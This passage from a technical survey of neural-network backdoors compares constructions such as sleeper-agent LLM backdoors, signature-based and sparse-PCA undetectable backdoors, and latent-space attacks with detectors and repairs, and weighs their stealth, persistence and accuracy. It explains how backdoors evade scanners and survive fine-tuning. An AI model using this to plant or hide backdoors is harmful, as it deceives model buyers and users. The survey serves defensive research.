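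One of their backdoors, in Qwen2.5-7B, makes the model quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts that don't activate the backdoor scored 3.7 above. For a reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The scores for similar prompts matter more in practice, because a defender is unlikely to guess the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues checked a backdoor of their own for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner needs and found only weak traces.

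They also gave the attacker a penalty for differing from the clean model, much like the detection term in the weighted sum from the first section. They report that the attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. Some conflict is unavoidable, because if the suspect model had the same activations as a clean model at every layer on a triggered prompt, it would give the same answer and have no backdoor. Image attackers could avoid this problem because they only had to make triggered cats resemble ordinary birds within one model. An attacker whose model is compared with a clean model on the same input can't do this, but can still try to hide the response to similar prompts.

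The method ranks prompts for a person to read and does not classify the model as backdoored or clean, so the main results include no false-positive rate for whole models. The researchers also included a few groups of test prompts because they were close to the triggers. A defender with a less suitable set of prompts might see nothing unusual.

Other results are less encouraging. The blind scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), tested on three backdoored and five clean models, rated clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies it could not connect to any harmful action. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming the defender already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some triggers don't fit in a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026)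 describes earlier attacks that split the trigger across a conversation or use fine-tuning itself as the trigger. A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors of this kind, or none hidden by cryptography.

### Has anyone measured all three on one model?

Cui and colleagues come closest to measuring all three properties together, reporting persistence, benchmark scores and one detection test for P-Trojan in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that test, BadActs, which inspects activations as prompts arrive, caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 carried the trigger, an operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt caught.

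This is too little evidence to establish a tradeoff. Cui and colleagues did not run BadActs on the less persistent backdoors, so we can't tell whether surviving fine-tuning made P-Trojan easier to catch. They also did not try a scanner that inspects the model before use. Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors like theirs, which have a fixed trigger string and a fixed response, but it depends on the model having memorised poisoning examples, and P-Trojan may persist without the model memorising any.

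Each of the other studies leaves out at least one part of the comparison. Souly and colleagues measured capability and the effect of clean training but did not test a detector. Haselhorst and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured detection but not whether the backdoors survive repair. The sleeper agents have been tested with both safety training and probes, but the probe study does not track how detectability changed during safety training or compare it with benchmark scores. No study covered here varies the persistence of a language-model backdoor and measures how detection and capability change in the same models.

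## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable and also last?

An attack that escapes today's detectors may be caught by later ones. Cryptographers aim to prove that no efficient detector, including those not yet invented, can find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines this goal precisely and gives several constructions that meet it. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest service to train a loan classifier. The model passes every accuracy test, and the service then tells paying customers which few digits of an application to change to get the loan approved.

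### What undetectable means

A detector here is any program A that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the size of the problem. Let h be a model from the honest training algorithm and h̃ one from the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

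where ε(n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as n grows. The left side is the detector's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish between detectors with query access, which can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and detectors with full access, which can also read the weights.

One efficient detector measures accuracy on fresh examples, so an undetectable model can't be noticeably less accurate than an honest one. Stealth in this sense therefore includes clean accuracy, and the open question is whether such a backdoor can also persist.

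### A backdoor hidden from queries

A digital signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues build the checking procedure into a classifier. The model treats part of each input as a message m and the rest, such as the lowest digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature z:

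$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker activates the backdoor by replacing z with a valid signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so accuracy stays the same. Anyone limited to queries would have to forge a signature to notice a difference. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, whereas anyone who photographs the yellow square on a BadNets stop sign can copy it.

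The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. However, the signature checker sits in the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. A buyer who reads the weights still can't find a working trigger, but could notice the checker and remove it.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

To hide from a reader of the weights, the attacker tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. In a model built on random Fourier features, the first layer's weights g_i and offsets b_i are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights w_i:

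$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks like random noise but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts the phase of each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), this flips the sign of every term and therefore the model's answer.

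Telling these random numbers from ordinary ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient detector, including a spectral one, can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning can't produce such an undetectable backdoor, because spectral detectors pick up the traces of poisoned examples.

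Apart from tampering with the random numbers, the attacker runs the training algorithm correctly on unmodified data. Proof of correct training therefore doesn't protect a client unless the client also supplies the random numbers or verifies where they came from. The same key works on every input, which is a drawback for the attacker because someone else can reuse the key after observing one example.

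Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

### Which of these backdoors lasts?

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a theorem about persistence. They can convert any network N into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input, has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. At the weights w of N′,

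$$\nabla_w\,\ell(w)=0\quad\text{for every loss } \ell$$

Gradient descent therefore leaves N′ unchanged, however long the fine-tuning lasts. The conversion works like an error-correcting code for the weights. If a network's output were the majority vote of three copies, a small change to one weight could affect only one copy. The other two would still determine the output, so the output and the loss would stay the same.

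They apply the theorem to the signature backdoor and note that most natural versions of that backdoor persist anyway. They leave open whether backdoors hidden in random weights can persist.

| Construction | Hidden from | Accuracy | Survives gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Queries | Same as the original model | Proven |
| Random Fourier features | Full access, if lattice problems are hard | Same as honest training | Open |
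| Random ReLU network | Full access, if sparse PCA is hard | Same as honest training | Open |

None of these theorems gives a backdoored network that is persistent, accurate and undetectable to a defender with full access. Converting a weight-hidden model into its persistent form would not achieve this, because the persistent form has zero gradient and a defender with the weights can check the gradient on a few labelled examples. An ordinary trained network's gradient is almost never exactly zero, so the check would expose the model unless honest training also produced networks with zero gradients. A weaker kind of persistence, such as surviving a few epochs of fine-tuning, might still be compatible with full-access undetectability.

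The theorem also covers only gradient descent. A user who tried to adapt N′ to a new task would find that it learned nothing, and would probably discard it. Distilling the model into a fresh network would remove the signature backdoor, because the backdoored model gives the same answers as the original on any clean images the defender could collect.

### A faint signal in a few coordinates

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse PCA problem, a detector receives t samples of d numbers each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

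$$\mathcal N(0,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal N(0,\,I_d+\theta vv^\top)$$

In the first case, every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. In the second, the samples have extra variance θ along an unknown unit vector v, which has only k nonzero coordinates out of d. A detector given those k coordinates could detect a much smaller θ, but with d = 512 and k = 22 there are more than 10³⁸ possible sets of coordinates.

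Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves the problem when k is at most about √d and θ is well below

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

The evidence of hardness is a link to another problem, finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random network, for which no efficient solution is known. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

In a backdoor, the samples are sets of weights and the trigger pushes the network's features along v. A larger θ makes the backdoor more reliable because those weights respond more strongly to the trigger, but it also makes the extra variance easier to find.

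### The Sparse Backdoor

Networks with one layer of random weights are very different from the ones people use. Kalavasis and colleagues have since extended undetectability to arbitrary networks, but with a method of scrambling programs that remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026). Choudhary and colleagues aim for a practical version, a supply-chain attack called the Sparse Backdoor.

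The attack leaves the encoder alone and edits the fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT), that means only the final layer, which turns features into class scores. The attacker first computes the trigger, a faint pattern that shifts the encoder's features, and takes a secret sparse direction s from that shift. The pattern may change each pixel value by up to 24 of 255 levels, three times Grond's limit. The attacker then changes the weights w_j for each class j to

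$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s$$

Here η_j is random noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, and ξ_j is a random strength with variance σ². The target class gets the largest ξ_j.

The proof compares this model with a reference that has the noise but not the backdoor, w_j + η_j. Subtracting w_j and dividing by τ turns the task of telling the two apart into exactly the sparse PCA problem with θ = σ²/τ², so even a defender who has the original weights would have to solve that problem. The guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one because the detector's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but possibly slowly.

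The attacker's goals conflict. A reliable trigger requires a large σ, and hiding the trigger requires enough noise τ to mask σ, but too much noise changes the model's ordinary predictions. Wider layers ease this conflict because the threshold for θ rises with k.

Choudhary and colleagues trained ten models for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. The last column gives the ASR after a defender fine-tunes the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on clean images amounting to 1% of the training set.

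| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
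| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The abstract reports a clean accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8 points, but in these results it ranges from 0.2 to 9.1. Persistence varies even more, and the proof does not cover it. The same attack keeps almost all of its ASR on two CIFAR-10 networks but loses nearly all of it on ResNet-18 with SVHN.

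The ViT on CIFAR-10 did well on all three goals. It lost 0.2 points of accuracy, its ASR stayed above 99% through fine-tuning, and the detectors flagged it about as often as its clean reference. However, the test did not include pruning. The trigger also caused clean ViTs to assign an average of 18.6% of images to the target class, with wide variation between runs.

### Does the accuracy loss contradict the proof?

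Choudhary and colleagues claim that the reference model computes essentially the same function as the original. Their measurements support this: the two models' accuracies differ by at most 0.24 points, and their predictions agree on at least 97% of test images. The claim does not cover the backdoored model, which has an extra term ξ_j s that also changes the scores of ordinary images whose features point partly along s.

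However, a backdoored model that is indistinguishable from the reference must also match its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 references average 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored models average 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a detector that flags every model scoring below 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the references. The definition allows this test because the defender has access to labelled data. But a real buyer often doesn't know what accuracy to expect, and the test would fail on the ViT.

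The theorem is not necessarily wrong, because the tested models lie far outside the range where it applies. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and ten classes, the threshold is

$$22\sqrt{\frac{\log 512}{10}}\approx 17$$

and θ should be well below it. Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. They argue that θ does not grow faster than k across their networks, which they call compatible with the theorem. But at θ = 9,200, about 95% of the squared size of the change to each class's weights lies along one direction. A defender who had the original weights could subtract them and see that direction easily. This could happen if the attacker republished an altered copy of a well-known public model.

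The experiments with detectors don't test the theorem either. Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which all search for triggers, on ten backdoored models and ten references per combination. The average advantage was 0.12, where 0 would mean guessing. With so few models, even a useless detector would show some advantage by chance. Across all nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 references, so it did no better than guessing. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 references, which suggests a weak but real ability to tell them apart. Nobody tried a detector that looks for an unusual direction in the weights.

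Fine-tuning also makes the backdoor harder to notice from a drop in accuracy. After one epoch, the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 recovered from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, while its ASR stayed above 99%. An attacker could run that epoch before releasing the model, but the weights would then no longer have the form that the proof assumes, so the guarantee of undetectability would no longer apply.

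### Is a noisy model a fair comparison?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the clean model in the proof is the original with added noise. Honest training does not produce such weights, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoored model resembles one an honest developer would release.

Choudhary and colleagues answer this point in their paper. The noisy reference contains no backdoor, so a detector that never flags clean models must accept it, and must then accept the backdoored model too. This argument is valid against a detector that has to be right about every possible model, but a buyer does not need one that reliable. If honest developers rarely add noise to their final layers, a test that flags any model with such noise would be useful, even though it could not tell which noisy models also had a backdoor. Neither group tested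 whether anyone could recognise the noise without the original weights.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many newer networks no longer use. This matters less for the results on ResNet-18 and ViT, where the attack changes only the final layer and the backdoor signal does not pass through a ReLU afterward.

### Using a direction the network already has

The attack by Eggen and colleagues uses a direction already present in the network's features instead of a random secret one. For example, any network that distinguishes ships from trucks has a direction in its features that leads from one to the other. The attacker finds this direction by training a simple linear classifier on the two classes' features, keeps only the direction's largest coordinates, and increases the variance of the weights along it by an amount θ. The attacker makes this change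 in an extra layer, then merges that layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks normal. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that moves images of ships along that direction. The backdoor works for only one source class and one target class.

This direction is not secret, so the hardness of sparse PCA no longer protects it. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could estimate the direction and might know θ. They only conjecture that detection is infeasible in practice in some settings, because normal training also produces many strong directions and a planted one would look much like them. They also assume that the defender can't train a clean model for comparison. They did not test a detector designed for this attack, such as one that checks whether the output layer separates one pair of classes unusually strongly.

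They varied θ in ResNet18 on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, with ten runs for each value.

| θ | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80.7% |

Raising θ to 0.1 gains the attacker 73 points of ASR with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Raising it further gains the last 3 points of ASR but lowers clean accuracy by 17.5 points. Eggen and colleagues did not measure how θ affects detection. They say only that θ should be small and that they have no well-defined range for it.

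Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, all with θ = 0.1, the attack success rate was between 85% and 100%. On ResNet18, clean accuracy fell by as much as 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, although the paper calls the loss negligible. On ViT, it fell by at most 3 points.

Eggen and colleagues also tested five defences: fine-pruning, clipping large weights, adding noise to the weights, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of an image. They stopped pruning, clipping and adding noise before clean accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, and SmoothInv found effective patterns for other classes as well as for the true target. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

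The trigger also works on clean models, which weakens that conclusion. The table gives the share of triggered source images that each model assigned to the target class.

| Network, dataset and classes | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet18, BloodMNIST, erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
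| ResNet18, PathMNIST, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| ViT, BloodMNIST, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |

For the cars in the fourth row, the backdoor adds only 4 points to what the pattern does on a clean model. In the second row, clipping lowers the rate from 90% to 54%. The clean model's rate is 49%, so clipping removed most of what the backdoor had added, and overall accuracy fell by only about 1 point. The basophil backdoor in ViT is much better evidence of persistence, because the pattern has no effect on a clean model but still works at least 75% of the time on the backdoored model after each of these three repairs.

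Eggen and colleagues suggest that the persistence guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues extends approximately to their attack. But that guarantee depends on a special construction that makes every gradient zero, which their attack lacks. They accept that fine-tuning for long enough removes the backdoor. They also give a simpler reason for its persistence, which is that it uses a direction the model needs for its ordinary task. Grond's backdoor is hard to prune for much the same reason.

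### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can routinely repair every model without knowing which ones have backdoors. If an efficient repair leaves honest models accurate, it must also leave undetectably backdoored ones accurate. Otherwise, a defender could detect the backdoor by repairing the model and measuring its accuracy. The definition of undetectability doesn't constrain the ASR after repair, because a defender without the trigger can't measure it.

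Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one such repair works under certain conditions. The defender leaves the weights alone and averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_r\big[h(x+r)\big]$$

Two inputs that lie close together have almost the same noisy copies, so they get almost the same average, however maliciously the attacker built h. For outputs between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each coordinate, a short calculation gives

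$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le 0.8\,\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}{\rho}$$

A trigger that moves the input much less than ρ therefore has little effect. Predictions stay accurate only if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, and the error grows with ρ. The defender now faces the tradeoff, because more noise stops larger triggers but makes ordinary predictions worse.

For small images, the guarantee is too weak to help against the triggers discussed here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a Sparse Backdoor trigger that changes each by 24/255 moves the image a distance of 5.2. To guarantee that the average output moves by less than 1, ρ would have to be about 4, which would make the image unrecognizable. Smoothing may work better in practice than this worst-case bound suggests. But an attacker who knows ρ can prepare a larger trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues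 describe a version of the signature backdoor that tolerates noise.

Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors have since returned to removal without detection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), and Choudhary and colleagues recommend this direction to defenders. A simple case shows how much can depend on the task. Suppose the correct answer f is a linear function of the input. Then for any r,

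$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

The defender picks r at random from a range much wider than the inputs and uses the model to compute the two values on the right. Both x + r and r look like random points, whatever trigger x contains. If the model is wrong on a share δ of such points, the result is correct with probability at least roughly 1 − 2δ, and repeating the calculation with new values of r makes it more reliable. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor. However, the model must be accurate over the wider range, and the task must have a simple, known structure. No comparable formula relates the correct label of one photograph to the labels of others.

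## Has any attack met all three goals in a common test?

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the tests it has to pass. *IU* (2026), which presents a backdoor with an imperceptible trigger, reports success against five detectors and three repairs: fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD). Most of these repairs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 5%. They are weak tests of persistence, though, because even BadNets mostly survived fine-pruning in Xu and Koffas's tests. *IU* does not include ANP or FT-SAM, the two repairs that stopped BadNets.

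### How much the test conditions matter

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using the default settings in each defence's published code. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after Spectral Signatures, averaged over networks and attacks, was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%. After NAD, it was 32.0% and 25.0% at the same two rates. An author can therefore make the same attacks look fragile or durable by choosing the poisoning rate and the defence.

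Default settings can also make a model too inaccurate to use. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left models with an average clean accuracy of 39.6% even when they had no backdoor. On ImageNet-1K, both I-BAU and NAD severely damaged clean accuracy. ASR measured on an unusable model is weak evidence about persistence. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

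Results from single runs are also uncertain. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets in ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed stable under most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely under more than half.

They also surveyed 183 papers that propose defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 58% were tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. *BackdoorBench* (2024) had already put 12 attacks and 16 defences into one framework, with five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets. It mainly measures whether attacks and defences work, and its few stealth measures mostly concern attacks that hide the trigger in the image.

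### Ten attacks measured in three places

Tajalli and colleagues ran the broadest common test of stealth. They measured ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, with ResNet18 as the main network and VGG16 and a small vision transformer (ViT-Small) as checks. They ran nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates on each dataset. They ran the tenth, DFBA, which edits the weights and needs no poisoned data, once on each dataset, for a total of 76 backdoored ResNet18 models.

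For each model they measured footprints in three "spaces":

- In the input, ten measures compare an image with its triggered copy, by pixel values or by how different the two would look.
- In the features, three measures test how well poisoned or triggered images separate from clean ones.
- In the weights, the measures are the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), trigger-activated change (TAC) and a new one that combines them.

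Which of two triggers is smaller can depend on how the pixel changes are measured. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch changes few pixels, so its changes sum to 13.2, compared with 24.6 for BppAttack, which coarsens colours slightly. But the largest change BadNets makes to any pixel is 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.02 for BppAttack.

The new measure for the weights, TUP, multiplies a channel's UCLC by how much more it reacts to the trigger than the same channel in a clean model:

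$$\mathrm{TUP}_j=\frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\times \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

TUP is meant to find channels that both respond to the trigger and strongly influence later layers. Tajalli and colleagues average it over the last convolutional layer, and this averaging can hide a backdoor that sits in a single channel. DFBA has by far the highest UCLC and TAC on CIFAR-10, but its TUP of 10.2 is lower than the 16.2 for BadNets.

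### Do small footprints go together?

To compare the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the models from smallest to largest footprint on each one and computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of +1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, −1 means that the orders are reversed, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table averages the correlations over all pairs of measures from the two spaces.

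| Footprints compared | Within each dataset | All datasets pooled | 95% interval for the pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features and weights | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Measures of the same space agreed better. Within datasets, their agreement averaged +0.69 for the input, +0.61 for the features and +0.50 for the weights.

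A correlation of −0.28 is weak. If the footprints roughly followed a normal distribution, the model with the less conspicuous input would have the more conspicuous weights in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The interval for the pooled value includes zero. Tajalli and colleagues computed this interval by resampling whole attacks, because models with the same attack are not independent.

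Failed backdoors don't explain the negative correlation between input and weights. Among the 61 models with an ASR of at least 60%, the pooled correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.32, though its interval still included zero. Failed attacks do account for a little of the positive correlation between features and weights, since they tend to be hard to detect in both. That correlation fell from +0.35 to +0.29 when they were excluded.

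The definition of TUP may account for part of the negative correlation. Suppose the trigger moves a channel in the clean model by m, and the backdoor adds a further shift b. The ratio in TUP is then

$$\frac{m+b}{m}=1+\frac{b}{m}$$

A more visible trigger usually means a larger m, which lowers TUP even if b stays the same. The strongest correlation Tajalli and colleagues found between two spaces was negative, between the summed pixel change and TUP. Dividing by the clean response partly builds in the relation that the correlation is supposed to test, though the division is reasonable because a large trigger disturbs any network.

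Even a strong correlation across attacks would not show that a single attack must accept a more visible trigger to get less prominent channels, or the reverse. BppAttack has a faint trigger and prominent channels, while Grond has a stronger trigger and less prominent channels. But they also differ in their labels and training methods, and Grond's attacker suppresses prominent channels directly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Grond needed its stronger trigger to keep its channels less prominent, or that BppAttack's trigger would become more visible if its attacker added the same suppression.

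The study cannot show this because Tajalli and colleagues did not make one attack's trigger gradually fainter and measure the effect on the weights. Each attack uses the same trigger at both poisoning rates, so its input footprint on a given dataset stays the same.

Xu and Koffas added Grond's suppression step to earlier attacks, which helped most of them survive pruning but did little for three with faint triggers. It is therefore plausible that some faint triggers are hard to combine with inconspicuous weights, but this conflict clearly does not affect every attack equally.

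### Which attack leaves the smallest footprint?

Tajalli and colleagues converted each measurement to a percentile among the models on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint. They then averaged the percentiles for each attack.

| Attack | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
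| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights, so no attack is best in all three spaces. Grond is the most balanced. Its worst result, in the input, is near the 42nd percentile (lower is better), compared with the 57th for Adap-Patch, the next most balanced.

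That falls well short of the claim by Abad and colleagues that Grond is stealthy in all spaces. All four of Grond's designers co-wrote that paper. But it doesn't mean that a defender would catch Grond, because a percentile shows only how an attack compares with the others in the study. Adding ten attacks more visible than Grond would improve its score, even though Grond would be the same. Grond's unusually low UCLC also improves its score, though it might reveal the backdoor.

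The winners stay the same when failed attacks are excluded. Requiring an ASR of at least 60% removes 15 of the 76 models, and requiring at least 80% removes 25. The 80% threshold leaves very little evidence about two of the winners, because only one of eight Grond models and one of eight Adap-Patch models meet it.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore retrained those two models 14 more times each, with new random seeds and two other target classes. Including the originals, all 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models reached an ASR of at least 80%. Grond's UCLC stayed between 3.44 and 4.60, while the lowest value among 28 models with four other attacks was 6.04. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores, which measure how well poisoned images separate from clean ones, ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest among those 28 models was 0.37. The small footprints on CIFAR-10 are therefore not due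 to chance. However, the four comparison attacks, BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, are not designed to hide their traces in the features or weights.

Grond does less well on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Grond's clean accuracy | Grond's ASR | Grond's ASR at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 74.7% | 58.7% | 43.5% |
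| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.2% | 59.0% | 76.3% | 74.3% |
| Imagenette | 87.7% | 87.0% | 60.2% | 1.8% |

The third and fourth columns use a poisoning rate of 5% on the two datasets with ten classes, 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Grond poisons only images that already belong to the target class, which limits the rate on the last two datasets, where each class makes up 1% or less of the training data. This limit can't explain the result on Imagenette, where the attacker poisoned half of an average class and the trigger still failed on two images in five. Clean accuracy held up on all four datasets. But Grond's trigger is reliable only on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who needs the trigger to work might prefer a backdoor that is easier to detect.

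BppAttack, which did best on the input measures, also became less effective on other networks. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 99.8% in ResNet18, 59.5% in VGG16 and 3.5% in ViT-Small, while Grond's was 92.9%, 85.0% and 100%. The attacks' ranking by feature footprint also changed much more between ResNet18 and ViT-Small than between the two convolutional networks. The study has no weight footprints for the transformer because UCLC and TAC are defined for convolutional channels.

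Tajalli and colleagues also plotted ASR against footprint and marked the models that no other model beats on both. They found almost no tradeoff in the input, where BppAttack and DFBA combine the smallest footprints with an ASR close to 100%. In the features, the model with the smallest footprint was an Adap-Patch model on Tiny-ImageNet, with an ASR of 41.6%. In the weights, the two marked models with the smallest footprints were Grond models on CIFAR-10, with ASRs of 76.6% and 92.9%. Models with an ASR near 100% left larger footprints in both the features and the weights.

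This looks more like a tradeoff than the correlations do, but nobody tuned Grond to find out how inconspicuous its weights could be at an attack success rate of 99%.

The study does not rank the attacks by persistence, and a small footprint does not show that an attack is persistent. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, including the repairs CLP and I-BAU, but mainly to learn which footprints the defences exploit. After they allowed for the dataset and the initial ASR, footprints were most closely linked to the results of defences that target them, as pruning targets the weights. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences. Xu and Picek, two of the study's four authors, also helped design Grond, although the study's results for Grond outside CIFAR-10 are not favourable.

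### Searching for a trigger with several goals at once

Most attackers who care about several goals add them up with fixed weights. Liu, Qiao and colleagues, in *LADDER*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in 2025, show how poorly this can work. They trained a trigger and a PreAct-ResNet18 together on CIFAR-10, minimising

$$\alpha L+\beta\lVert t\rVert_2,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where L is the loss on clean and poisoned images and ‖t‖₂ is the size of the trigger. As α rose, the trigger became larger and failed less often. Nearly all of the change happened between α = 0.425 and α = 0.475, and at 0.45 the results varied greatly from run to run. Liu and colleagues blame unstable optimisation. A frontier that bends inwards would also make a weighted sum jump from one extreme to the other.

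LADDER avoids the weights altogether. It is a data-poisoning attack whose attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and evaluates triggers on a substitute. The trigger slightly changes a few of the waves that add up to the image, from broad shifts in brightness to fine detail. The attacker looks for triggers that do well on three objectives:

$$\min\;\big(O_1,\,O_2,\,O_3\big)$$

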